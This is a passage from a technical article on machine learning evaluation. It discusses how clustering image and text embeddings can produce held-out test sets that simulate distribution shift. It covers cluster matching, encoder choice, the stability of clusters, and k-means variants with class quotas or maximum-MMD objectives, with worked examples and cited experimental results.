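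The effect of $\rho$ also differs between datasets. If the small clusters hold a share $s$ of the data, the training set shrinks to a fraction $1-s+s/\rho$ of its original size. At $\rho=100$, Nodet and colleagues retained 72.5% of ordinary MNIST, 53% of a dataset of poker hands and 92% of the jm1 dataset, which implies that the small clusters held about 28%, 47% and 8% of the data. Most of the loss has already occurred at $\rho=10$, where MNIST is down to 75%. Nodet and colleagues describe no rebalancing afterwards, so a class with a larger share of its examples in small clusters loses more of them, and $p(y)$ changes as well.

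Nodet and colleagues keep every cluster at its natural frequency in their test sets, which makes this a milder test than holding clusters out. They note that they only under-represented some groups, and that groups absent from one side would be harder to handle. They compared a classifier trained on both the thinned data and a small trusted sample from the original distribution with methods that use the trusted sample to reweight the thinned data. Averaged over all values of $\rho$ and about three dozen datasets, the best reweighting method improved Cohen's kappa (agreement with the true labels beyond chance) by 0.01 or less. With the largest trusted samples, for example, it scored 0.729 against 0.719. The small gain suggests that thinning did little harm, as expected from a milder test, although the methods may also have corrected for it poorly.

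### Six clusters of CelebA faces

The DINOv2 experiment in the appendix of *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* leaves clusters 3 and 6 out of training entirely and uses them as the test set. Its four training sets are clusters 1 and 4, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 2 and 5. Of the six possible pairs of these four clusters, the two missing are 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. This would make sense if clusters 1 to 3 came from one gender and clusters 4 to 6 from the other, because each missing pair would then contain only one class. The appendix doesn't state this, and the numbering could have another explanation.

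If the guess is right, the four training sets cover every way of combining two clusters of women with two clusters of men. Suppose that clusters 1 and 4 contain mostly dark-haired faces, 2 and 5 mostly blond, and 3 and 6 mostly brown-haired. Training on 1 and 4 would give a marginal shift. Training on 1 and 5 would link hair colour to gender, and that link would be useless on the brown-haired test faces, though not reversed. Comparing accuracy between these training sets would show how much the choice of clusters to join affects it.

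The published results do not allow that comparison because they show each method's change in accuracy relative to ResNet18, separately for each training set. They show which methods beat ResNet18 on a given pair of clusters, but not how far accuracy fell or which pair was hardest.

Faces may also be difficult for any such design. *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024) reports that George, the training method based on clusters within classes, works well on coloured digits but much less well on human faces, where the clusters are less distinct.

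### Matching clusters by their position

A researcher can try to recover the right join from the embeddings. Red 3s and red 8s differ in shape, but if the encoder represents colour in a similar way for every digit, both should lie in the same direction from the centre of their class. The researcher calculates each cluster's offset,

$$o_{y,j}=\mu_{y,j}-\mu_y,$$

where $\mu_{y,j}$ is the mean of the cluster and $\mu_y$ the mean of the class, and joins the clusters with the most similar offsets.

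Joining clusters across classes has a precedent in domain adaptation, the field that adjusts classifiers to data from new sources. *Discovering Latent Domains for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (Hoffman, Kulis and colleagues, 2012) presents an algorithm for sorting training images into unlabelled domains, such as the line drawings and photographs that a web search for "person" or "bicycle" returns. The algorithm clusters the images of each class, then groups the cluster means into domains, with exactly one cluster from each class in every domain. It repeats the two stages until the assignments stop changing.

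Hoffman and colleagues compare the cluster means directly, without subtracting the class means. This does not change which one-to-one matching has the smallest total squared distance, because moving all the clusters of one class by the same amount changes the total equally for every such matching. For example, suppose that shape lies along one axis of the embedding and colour along another, with red 3s at (0, 1), green 3s at (0, −1), red 8s at (10, 1) and green 8s at (10, −1). Matching by colour gives a total of 200, and crossing the colours gives 208. The difference in shape contributes 200 to both totals. The result holds only if every cluster has exactly one partner. If each cluster were simply matched to the nearest cluster of the other class, several could be matched to the same one.

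In *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation*, Gong, Grauman and Sha assign images directly to domains, without forming separate clusters first. They make the domains differ as much as possible while keeping the class shares in each domain roughly the same as in the whole dataset. They measure the difference with squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of two samples in a space defined by a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs.

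In the example with equal numbers of each kind of digit, this criterion prefers to divide by colour. Let $s$ be the kernel's similarity between the two shapes and $c$ its similarity between the two colours, both between 0 and 1. With a Gaussian kernel and separate axes for shape and colour, the squared distance is

$$(1+s)(1-c)\ \text{for red against green,}\qquad (1-s)(1-c)\ \text{for the crossed division.}$$

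The colour division therefore always gives a larger value than the crossed one. Dividing the digits into 3s and 8s would give $(1-s)(1+c)$, which is even larger if the shapes differ more than the colours, but the constraint on class shares excludes that division.

Gong and colleagues compared their domains with those from Hoffman and colleagues' method in five tests on images and video. They trained on each discovered domain, measured accuracy on data from new sources, and took the best domain for each source. Their own domains did better in every test, by 1.8 to 10 percentage points. Hoffman and colleagues' domains did worse than the original datasets in four of the five tests. These results are some indirect evidence against matching cluster means, since a domain can be useful for training without matching a nuisance attribute across classes.

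Another option is to cluster all the classes together, if the features depend little on the class. A cluster number then has the same meaning for every class, so there are no separate clusters to join. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) does this for photographs, cartoons and sketches. Throughout training, its clusters matched these three styles closely and the object categories only slightly. But sketches and photographs differ greatly, and a subtle nuisance attribute may be much harder to separate from the class.

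All these methods rely on the attribute having a similar effect on embeddings across classes. Matching can fail if a change of background moves cat embeddings in one direction and dog embeddings in another. A variation that exists in only one class, such as the bar through a 7, has no correct match, but a one-to-one rule will still pair its cluster with one from another class. The researcher can look for matches with unusually large distances and leave those clusters out.

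### Trying several joins

If the embeddings do not suggest a clear match, the researcher can repeat the experiment with many random joins, but the average alone would be hard to interpret. If one join gave the 87.81% that Hu and colleagues measured on faces under a marginal shift, and another gave the 28.34% they measured under a conditional shift, the average would be about 58%, which is far from both results. Averaging over random joins also gives more weight to conditional shifts as the number of classes grows, because a smaller share of the possible joins avoids a link between the attribute and the label.

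The lowest, median and highest accuracies are more informative. If they are close together, the classifier probably makes little use of whatever separates the clusters. A wide range suggests that it relies on some property of the clusters, and accuracy below chance suggests that the link between that property and the class is reversed in the test set. To rule out luck in training, the researcher should train several times on the same join and check that the scores vary less than they do between joins.

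Researchers also need to test several strengths of shift. *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think* reports that a network's robustness can be inconsistent across degrees of shift, and advises caution about conclusions drawn from only a few of them. Thinning the held-out clusters at several ratios would produce different degrees of shift, but would require more training runs. Small problems have fewer joins to test. With two classes and two clusters in each, there are only two ways to pair the clusters, so a researcher can report both.

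## What clusters of embeddings capture

Joining clusters carefully is useful only if the clusters already differ in a nuisance attribute.

1. Inputs with nearby embeddings have similar attributes.
2. Within a class, most of the variation between embeddings comes from nuisance attributes.
3. A cluster held out from a class therefore differs from the rest of the class in its nuisance attributes.

If examples with nearby embeddings had little in common, the held-out cluster would be an arbitrary part of the class. If they shared an attribute that was not a nuisance, such as a cat's breed, a drop in accuracy would not mean that the classifier had relied on the wrong features.

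### Clusters compared with annotated groups

Researchers can check whether nearby embeddings share attributes by clustering a dataset whose attributes are known. A common choice is Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) embedded the Waterbirds test images with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and ran k-means. They report that each cluster generally, but not perfectly, corresponds to one combination of bird and background. They show this with two plots, one coloured by cluster and one by combination, but give no agreement score. They also clustered both kinds of bird together, so some of the match may reflect the kind of bird rather than the background.

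The main experiment by Chen and colleagues provides indirect evidence of what clusters capture. They chose the most confident of several trained classifiers, either for each input or for each cluster of inputs. Choosing by cluster raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points on three image datasets, which fits the idea that images in a cluster have something relevant in common. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The groups in MultiNLI depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation, and the clusters did not match those groups.

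*No Subclass Left Behind* compares the clusters that George found within each class with the groups on which the classifier did badly. For each group, it reports the precision of the best-matching cluster (the share of the cluster that belongs to the group) and its recall (the share of the group that falls in the cluster). Both exceeded the values below in every run. BiT is a network pretrained on a large collection of other images.

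| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using BiT embeddings | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Benign skin lesions photographed without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |

A cluster with low precision can still produce a large shift. Of 1,000 water birds, 50 are on land. At the values in the first row, the cluster would contain about 46 of these and 194 birds on water. If a researcher held it out, land backgrounds would make up 19% of the test birds and under 1% of the training birds. But four out of five test images would still have water backgrounds, so the average accuracy would hide much of the classifier's lower accuracy on land backgrounds.

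The same paper measured how much clusters hide in this way. An ordinary classifier had 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds overall, 76.8% on its worst cluster and 63.3% on its worst annotated group. On the faces, the figures were 95.7%, 56.7% and 40.3%. Without group labels, the clusters therefore revealed about 60% of the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and about 70% on the faces.

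George adds two steps to k-means. It first compresses the features with UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, and then searches for small clusters by dividing the data more finely. Its developers included this search because k-means often missed small groups, even well-separated ones.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Domino*. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a model and at least one known group on which the model did badly. Their method, also called Domino, clusters embeddings together with the true labels and the model's predictions. It found the known groups in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found them in at most 23%. A cluster split uses less information than Domino because it ignores the model's predictions. The 36% may slightly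 understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can also have real weaknesses that nobody annotated.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) retested several of these methods, along with plain k-means, in *CB-SLICE*. For each known group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of that cluster's ten most typical members belonged to the group. The table shows the average share for an ordinary network.

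| Dataset | Domino | George | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| CelebA faces | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Waterbirds has two known groups, so a score of 0.05 means one correct image in twenty. Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means does badly because it ignores the model's errors. That is probably not the whole reason, because George, which they describe as clustering a projection of the embeddings within each class, scores far higher. Clustering one class at a time may explain part of the difference. The test is also hard for cluster splits because the groups are rare. An attribute that divides a class evenly should be easier to find.

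A cluster that seems to match a description may contain only some of the examples that fit it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the complete group it seems to represent. If a held-out cluster consists mostly of cats on snow, a model's accuracy on it may differ from its accuracy on cats on snow in general.

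### Subtypes, difficult cases and wrong labels

The premise that variation within a class is mostly nuisance variation has less support. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, 60% of runs on handwritten digits split the 7s into two clusters with different writing styles. Dogs could also be split by breed, especially with the ResNet-50 encoder that several of these studies used, which learned to distinguish breeds because ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred of them. If a classifier fails on pugs because its training set had none, the problem is a lack of examples of a relevant feature, not misuse of the background.

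Clusters can also separate easy examples from difficult ones. The skin-lesion dataset in the same paper contains benign and malignant lesions, and about half of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch unrelated to the disease. A cluster split should find this kind of nuisance attribute, and George separated the images with and without a patch almost perfectly once the researchers merged its smaller clusters. But in 70% of runs, it also divided the images without a patch into two kinds. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

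The lesions that needed a biopsy were harder for the classifier as well as for doctors. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one) was 0.957 overall and 0.875 when the benign lesions included only those that had needed a biopsy. The classifier had trained on lesions of this kind, so its score could be lower without any distribution shift. If a researcher held out the biopsy cluster, some of the fall in performance would come from the difficulty of these lesions rather than from the shift.

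Wrong labels have a similar effect. A few dogs labelled as cats will probably have embeddings far from those of most cats, so k-means could put them in a separate cluster. If 20% of the labels in a held-out cluster were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 80% on it. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common kinds of weak spot: rare groups, groups that break a correlation, and groups with unusually many wrong labels. They deliberately created the wrong labels in their test cases, so their results do not measure how often such clusters occur in ordinary data.

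### Traces of image resolution

Technical traces, such as those left by resizing or compression, are nuisance attributes by definition. A cluster of examples that share such traces fits the argument, but the resulting test may be of little interest to someone concerned about new surroundings.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained three networks to identify which of three large collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time, compared with 33% for chance and 45% for human experts in an earlier study. Much of their success came from the original size of the images, which leaves faint traces even after every image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels. When the researchers gave the networks meaningless textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83%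 of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the distortions introduced by resizing were right 88% to 89% of the time, more often than those trained on the images themselves.

The researchers then embedded the images with DINOv2, compressed the embeddings with UMAP and ran k-means with three clusters. Under the best matching of clusters to collections, 46.95% of images fell in the right cluster. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this close to chance, although it is almost 14 points higher. The normalised mutual information (NMI), an agreement score that here runs from 0 to 100, was 6.6. Among the correctly grouped images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and interiors, those from DataComp looked like product photographs, and those from YFCC were largely outdoor scenes.

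DINOv2's embeddings still contained the technical traces. In another experiment, the researchers compared DataComp images with copies that a second network had enlarged and sharpened. A linear classifier trained on the DINOv2 embeddings told the two versions apart 76.6% of the time, while k-means clustering did so 50.0% of the time, no better than chance.

K-means follows the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it can miss a difference that a linear classifier finds. Suppose four images have embeddings (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), where the first coordinate reflects the subject and the second the resolution. Grouping by subject gives a within-cluster sum of squares of 4, and grouping by resolution gives 100. K-means minimizes this sum, so with two clusters it will group the images by subject. A linear classifier can ignore the first coordinate and separate the resolutions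 perfectly.

This limits what a researcher can infer from a small accuracy drop on a cluster split, because the classifier might depend heavily on a property that no cluster isolates, as the three networks depended on traces of resizing. But a split made with DINOv2 is less likely to test image size by accident.

Clustering within a class could weaken that protection. Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered images of every subject together, so differences in subject could outweigh other differences. If all the images in the example had the same subject, only the second coordinate would vary, and k-means would divide them by resolution. Images in a real class vary in many other ways, but differences too small to affect the clusters of a whole collection may matter more within one class.

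### What inputs and labels cannot settle

Even with a better encoder or clustering algorithm, it can still be unclear what a cluster captures. Suppose most of the Persian cats in a dataset are on sofas, most of the tabbies are in gardens, and k-means finds two clusters that match this division. "Breed" and "background" both describe the clusters well, and the class labels give no reason to prefer either description.

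In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a related limit on training methods designed to learn only from invariant features, which keep the same relation to the label in every data source. In their example, a digit's shape and colour each suggest one of two labels, and the dataset pools two sources of equal size.

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
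| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two processes produce exactly these shares. In the first, shape is the invariant feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second, colour is the invariant feature. It matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. No algorithm can distinguish the two processes without a record of which source each example came from.

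The general theorem states that for any pooled dataset of this kind, a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels, so a method can succeed only with a further assumption. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with EIIL, which infers the sources using an ordinary classifier. EIIL had a test accuracy of 67.2% when shape was invariant. When colour was invariant, it still relied on shape and scored 17.8%. A method that received the true sources scored 66.4% when shape was invariant and 84.7% when colour was.

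The theorem applies only partly to evaluation. A training algorithm has to rely on some features rather than others, but a researcher can hold out the sofa cluster and measure accuracy on it without deciding whether it represents a breed or a background. The images show cats either way, so the measured accuracy is valid for them. But the researcher cannot tell from the inputs and labels why accuracy drops. The classifier may depend on gardens, or it may have been trained on too few Persians, and these problems need different remedies.

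A pretrained encoder also adds information from outside the dataset, which the theorem does not allow for. Its training images and objective may lead it to represent backgrounds more strongly than breeds. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this is an inductive bias, an assumption built into the method. It may suit one dataset and mislead on another, and we cannot tell which from the dataset alone.

After clustering, one could look for the relevant features by checking which ones keep the same relation to the label in every cluster, but this can fail. In the digit example, suppose that shape is the invariant feature and the clusters follow colour perfectly. Among digits whose shape indicates label 1, the label is 1 in 94% of cases if the colour also indicates 1, and in 35% if it does not. The relation between shape and label therefore differs between the clusters, and the check would wrongly reject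 shape.

Lin and colleagues show that extra information can help if it meets two conditions. It must add nothing about the label once the relevant features are known, and it must divide the data so that the relation between each nuisance attribute and the label varies. The date or location of a photograph often qualifies. In a test on predicting smiles, where smiling was linked to gender, ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. Supplying seven other annotated attributes, such as age and eyeglasses, raised this to 67.3%, but just one made no difference.

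To find out what the clusters in a split capture, researchers can compare them with any existing records and look at a sample of images from each. Inspecting the images does not always help. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that groups discovered in medical images can reflect real differences and still be hard to interpret clinically.

### How the choice of encoder changes the clusters

*What's in a Latent?* (Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) clustered images using six encoders and compared the clusters with the known sources of the images. Two of the encoders, DiT and Stable Diffusion 2.1, are diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The table shows the agreement between clusters and sources for five of the encoders, measured by NMI, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

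| Dataset and its sources | DiT | Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| VLCS: four photograph collections | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| TerraIncognita: wildlife camera locations | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| OfficeHome: art, clip art, product images, photographs | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

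No encoder is best on every dataset. Clustering DINOv2 or CLIP embeddings is almost no help in imitating a move to new wildlife cameras, while clustering Stable Diffusion embeddings helps somewhat. DINOv2 does best on OfficeHome.

Diffusion features also tend to follow object classes less closely than ResNet-50 features do. On PACS, the agreement between clusters and classes was 0.08 for DiT and 0.29 for ResNet-50. Thomas and Ghadiyaram suggest that training a network to generate images does not reward grouping them by class. They acknowledge that the encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible. The scores also come from clustering all classes together, so an encoder that groups images mainly by class could still separate the sources well within a single class.

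Lowe and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by using only encoders trained on ImageNet. Some had learned from its labels, and others were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned without labels, for example by giving similar embeddings to different crops of one image. On datasets close to ImageNet, the self-supervised encoders' clusters agreed less with the class labels, by an average of 9.8 points of adjusted mutual information. On distant datasets such as faces, digits and tumour tissue, they agreed more, by 4.1 points. Further training on ImageNet labels lowered their agreement on the distant datasets by 5.8 points. (These averages leave out masked autoencoders, which clustered poorly without further training.)

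A second experiment by Lowe and colleagues is more useful here, because a cluster split does not aim for high agreement with class labels. They clustered images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. With random backgrounds, agreement with the object classes fell from 71 to 60 for a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and from 58 to 40 for one of the self-supervised versions. Backgrounds generally influenced the self-supervised clusters more, which helps if a researcher wants the clusters to differ in background. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, was an exception when it used a vision transformer instead of a ResNet, with its score falling only from 73 to 61.

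### Why the classifier's own features can hide variation

A researcher could also take the embeddings from a classifier already trained on the task. This carries the risk that training has removed the variation that the clusters are supposed to find. Let $z$ be the embedding of an image with label $y$, and let the last layer compute the class scores $s = Wz+b$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

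$$\ell(z,y) = -s_y + \log\sum_{c} e^{s_c}.$$

For a fixed last layer, the loss is a convex function of the embedding $z$, so the average loss over the images of a class is never lower than the loss at their average embedding. Moving every cat to the average cat embedding would therefore lower the loss on cats or leave it unchanged. This means the loss can favor shrinking the differences between cats but does not favor preserving them. In the extreme case, all cats have the same embedding and k-means cannot separate them.

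Results from Eyuboglu and colleagues fit this account. On photographs, Domino was nearly 15 percentage points less precise when it used the trained classifier's own features than when it used BiT or CLIP. The gap was much smaller for groups that broke a correlation between an attribute and the label. For example, a classifier that uses sofas as evidence of cats has to encode some information about sofas.

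*No Subclass Left Behind* notes that if two groups within a class had identical distributions in the classifier's feature space, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means the groups are at least partly separated in that space. This may be why BiT helped so much on the blond men but did worse than the classifier's own features on the paper's other three datasets.

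The classifier's own features are useful for finding attributes that it already uses. An outside encoder is better for finding attributes that vary whether or not the classifier uses them. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) combines the classifier's predictions with embeddings from an outside encoder, which helps to identify features unrelated to the task, such as image artefacts. An outside encoder also produces the same test set for every model, though that set can still be harder for some models than for others.

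### Measuring stability with the adjusted Rand index

Clusters that change with every run are a poor basis for a test set. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, the cluster of biopsied lesions appeared in 70% of runs, so a single run could have missed it. The numbers assigned to clusters cannot be compared between runs, so the adjusted Rand index compares two runs by counting the pairs of inputs that both runs group together or both separate.

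Take $n$ inputs and two clusterings of them. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first clustering, $B$ the number that share one in the second, and $S$ the number that share one in both. If the cluster sizes stayed the same but the inputs were assigned at random, $S$ would average $E = AB/\binom{n}{2}$. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)-E}.$$

It equals 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones, and it can be negative.

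Suppose that k-means divides six cat photographs into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} with one random seed, and into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} with another. The first clustering has $3+3=6$ pairs that share a cluster, and the second has $1+6=7$. Four pairs share a cluster in both: 1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6. There are 15 pairs in total, so $E = 6\times7/15 = 2.8$ and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4-2.8}{6.5-2.8} \approx 0.32.$$

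The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs that are grouped together in both clusterings or separated in both, would be 10/15, or 0.67. Much of that agreement would occur by chance.

To check a cluster split, a researcher can run k-means on one class with ten different seeds and calculate the index for all 45 pairs of runs. The index can also compare clusters from two encoders if the number of clusters is the same. It is harder to interpret when the number of clusters changes, because it falls even if each new cluster lies entirely within an old one. For example, dividing {4, 5, 6} into {4, 5} and {6} gives 0.71. In that case, it makes sense to also compare the final splits, treating the training set and the test set as two clusters. A high value means that the test sets contain nearly the same images.

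The adjusted Rand index has a weakness when clusters differ greatly in size, so Lowe and colleagues preferred adjusted mutual information, although either measure would have led them to the same findings. They also found that clusters with a high silhouette score tended to agree better with the true classes, especially after compression with UMAP. The score is therefore useful for choosing the number of clusters when there are no labels, but it does not identify the attribute that separates the clusters.

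High stability also does not show which attribute the clusters capture. K-means could divide dogs by breed with every seed, and two encoders trained on ImageNet could agree because both had learned its breeds. A researcher can learn more by labeling the background and breed of, for example, 200 dogs and using the index to compare the clusters with each set of labels. A value of 0.6 for breed and 0.1 for background would suggest that holding out a cluster mainly tests the classifier on unfamiliar breeds.

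## Splits that control size, class balance and distance

Clusters that follow a nuisance attribute and stay the same from run to run can still make a poor test set. K-means does not control the size or class balance of each cluster, and both affect a classifier's accuracy. Several researchers have therefore modified k-means to control both during clustering. Some also look for the split with the greatest distance between its two sides.

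### How size and class shares change a score

The larger the held-out cluster, the less data remains for training. As with the coloured digits, a low score could then come from a small training set instead of unfamiliar content. Different class shares can also lower accuracy, even when the images do not change. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, derive the size of the effect. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of class $i$ in one dataset, $\pi'_i$ its share in another, and $\ell_i$ the classifier's average error on that class. If the images within each class follow the same distribution in both datasets, the errors differ by

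$$R'-R=\sum_i(\pi'_i-\pi_i)\,\ell_i.$$

For example, a classifier that gets 5% of cats and 25% of dogs wrong has an error of 15% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If the held-out cluster is one-fifth cats, the error rises to 21%, even though the cats and dogs themselves are no different.

Averaging per-class accuracies would remove this effect from the test score, but the split would still affect training. If the held-out cluster contains most of the dogs, few remain for training, so the classifier will probably recognise dogs less well. Keeping each class's share the same in the training and test sets is safer.

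### K-means with a quota for every class

*CLUSTERDATASPLIT* (Wecker, Friedrich and Adel, 2020) presented a version of k-means that does this for text. It produces folds for cross-validation, in which each fold serves once as the test set while the model trains on the others. Wecker and colleagues embed each text by averaging pretrained vectors for its words, then rescaling the result and reducing its number of dimensions.

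1. Set a quota for each class in each cluster. With five clusters, 1,000 positive reviews and 800 negative ones, every cluster gets 200 positive and 160 negative reviews.
2. Choose the starting centres.
3. Take one class at a time. For each example, calculate how much closer it is to its nearest centre than to its furthest, and sort the examples with the largest difference first.
4. Assign the examples in that order to their nearest centres. When a cluster has met its quota for the class, close it to that class, sort the remaining examples again and continue.
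5. Move each centre to the mean of all the examples in its cluster, whatever their class.
6. Within each class, swap pairs of examples between clusters if this brings them closer to their centres.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until there are no more useful swaps or the algorithm reaches a set limit.

Wecker and colleagues run this from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest variance within clusters.

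The quotas can force an example into a distant cluster. Suppose one class has examples at 0, 2, 3 and 10, the centres start at 0 and 10, and each cluster must contain two examples. Ordinary k-means would group 0, 2 and 3. With the quotas, 0 and 10 go to their own centres first, then 2 joins 0 and fills that cluster, so 3 has to join 10. This makes the held-out cluster less distinct, and examples near the boundary can have close neighbours in the other cluster.

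Step 5 also removes the need to join clusters across classes, because all the classes share the same centres. In the earlier example with one axis for shape and one for colour, the quotas rule out a division by digit. Two clusters with equal quotas have a within-cluster sum of squares of 100 if they follow colour and 104 if they cross it. But if the algorithm started from the crossed division, both centres would be at the same point and no swap would appear to reduce the sum, which is one reason to try several starting points.

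### Results on film reviews and patents

Wecker and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One has 61,398 sentences and phrases from film reviews, to be classified as positive or negative. The other has 6,458 patents, to be classified by field of technology from their titles and abstracts. The classifiers were pretrained language models, BERT for the reviews and SciBERT for the patents. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. For the patents, the score is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

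| Task and folds | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, clustered | 94.5 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 1.9 |
| Reviews, random | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 0.2 |
| Patents, clustered | 53.4 | 57.4 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 51.1 | 53.3 | 6.1 |
| Patents, random | 55.1 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 2.0 |

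Every classifier trained on four-fifths of the data with nearly the same class proportions, so neither training set size nor class balance can explain the lower averages on the clustered folds. The spread between folds grew much more than the average fell. On the reviews, the standard deviation was almost ten times as large for the clustered folds as for the random ones.

In both tasks, one fold accounts for much of the drop. Without fold 2, the clustered reviews average 94.1, which halves the gap to the random folds. Wecker and colleagues found that the texts in this fold were shorter than those in the other folds and often consisted of brief phrases that human annotators also find hard to classify. The low score may therefore reflect difficult examples more than missing training data, but a separate test is needed to distinguish the two causes.

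On the patents, the gap disappears without fold 3, because the other four clustered folds also average 55.8. Fold 4 scores higher than any random fold. In a plot of the embeddings, fold 3 is concentrated in one region, but so is fold 1, which has an ordinary score. Wecker and colleagues think the most likely cause of fold 3's low score is poor performance on rare classes. The quotas ensure that each fold has its share of a rare class, but the few examples in one fold may all be of a kind missing from the other folds.

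As with the coloured digits, the accuracy drop therefore depends heavily on the choice of cluster.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and two-cluster k-means

Quotas fix the size and class balance of a split, but not the size of the shift. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2025) looks for the split with the largest MMD between its two sides. Gong and colleagues also maximised this distance. Trying every possible split is infeasible for all but very small datasets, but Napoli and White show that the problem reduces to k-means with two clusters.

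Let $S$ be the whole dataset, with $n$ examples, divided into a training part $T$ with $n_T$ examples and a held-out part $V$ with $n_V$. A kernel places each example at a point in a feature space, and $\mu_S$, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_V$ are the means of the three sets in that space. Write $Q(A)$ for the sum of squared distances from the points in a set $A$ to their mean. The total sum of squares divides into the variation within the two parts and the variation between them:

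$$Q(S)=Q(T)+Q(V)+n_T\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert^2+n_V\lVert\mu_V-\mu_S\rVert^2.$$

The overall mean is the weighted average of the other two, $\mu_S=(n_T\mu_T+n_V\mu_V)/n$. Substituting this gives

$$\mu_T-\mu_S=\frac{n_V}{n}(\mu_T-\mu_V),\qquad \mu_V-\mu_S=-\frac{n_T}{n}(\mu_T-\mu_V).$$

The last two terms of the first equation then add up to $\frac{n_Tn_V}{n}\lVert\mu_T-\mu_V\rVert^2$. The distance between the two means is the MMD, so rearranging gives

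$$\text{MMD}^2=\lVert\mu_T-\mu_V\rVert^2=\frac{n}{n_Tn_V}\bigl(Q(S)-Q(T)-Q(V)\bigr).$$

$Q(S)$ is the same for every split, and the fraction in front is constant if the sizes are fixed. Among splits with the same sizes, the one with the largest MMD therefore has the smallest $Q(T)+Q(V)$, which is the k-means objective. This equivalence can fail when the sizes differ. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the means are 2 apart whether the held-out set is {0} or {0, 1}, but the within-cluster sums of squares are 2 and 1 respectively.

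As an example, the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 are split with two on each side. The kernel is linear, which leaves the points where they are. Their mean is 5 and $Q(S)$ is 82.

| One side | Other side | Means | Within-cluster sum | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 9, 10 | 0.5 and 9.5 | 1 | 81 |
| 0, 9 | 1, 10 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 81 | 1 |
| 0, 10 | 1, 9 | 5 and 5 | 82 | 0 |

If 0 and 1 belong to one class and 9 and 10 to the other, the first split puts each class entirely on one side. Requiring balanced classes rules out this split and lowers the largest possible squared distance from 81 to 1. If 0 and 9 are instead one class and 1 and 10 the other, the first split is already balanced, so the largest squared distance stays at 81. Balancing therefore keeps differences between classes from contributing to the shift, but still allows a large shift within each class.

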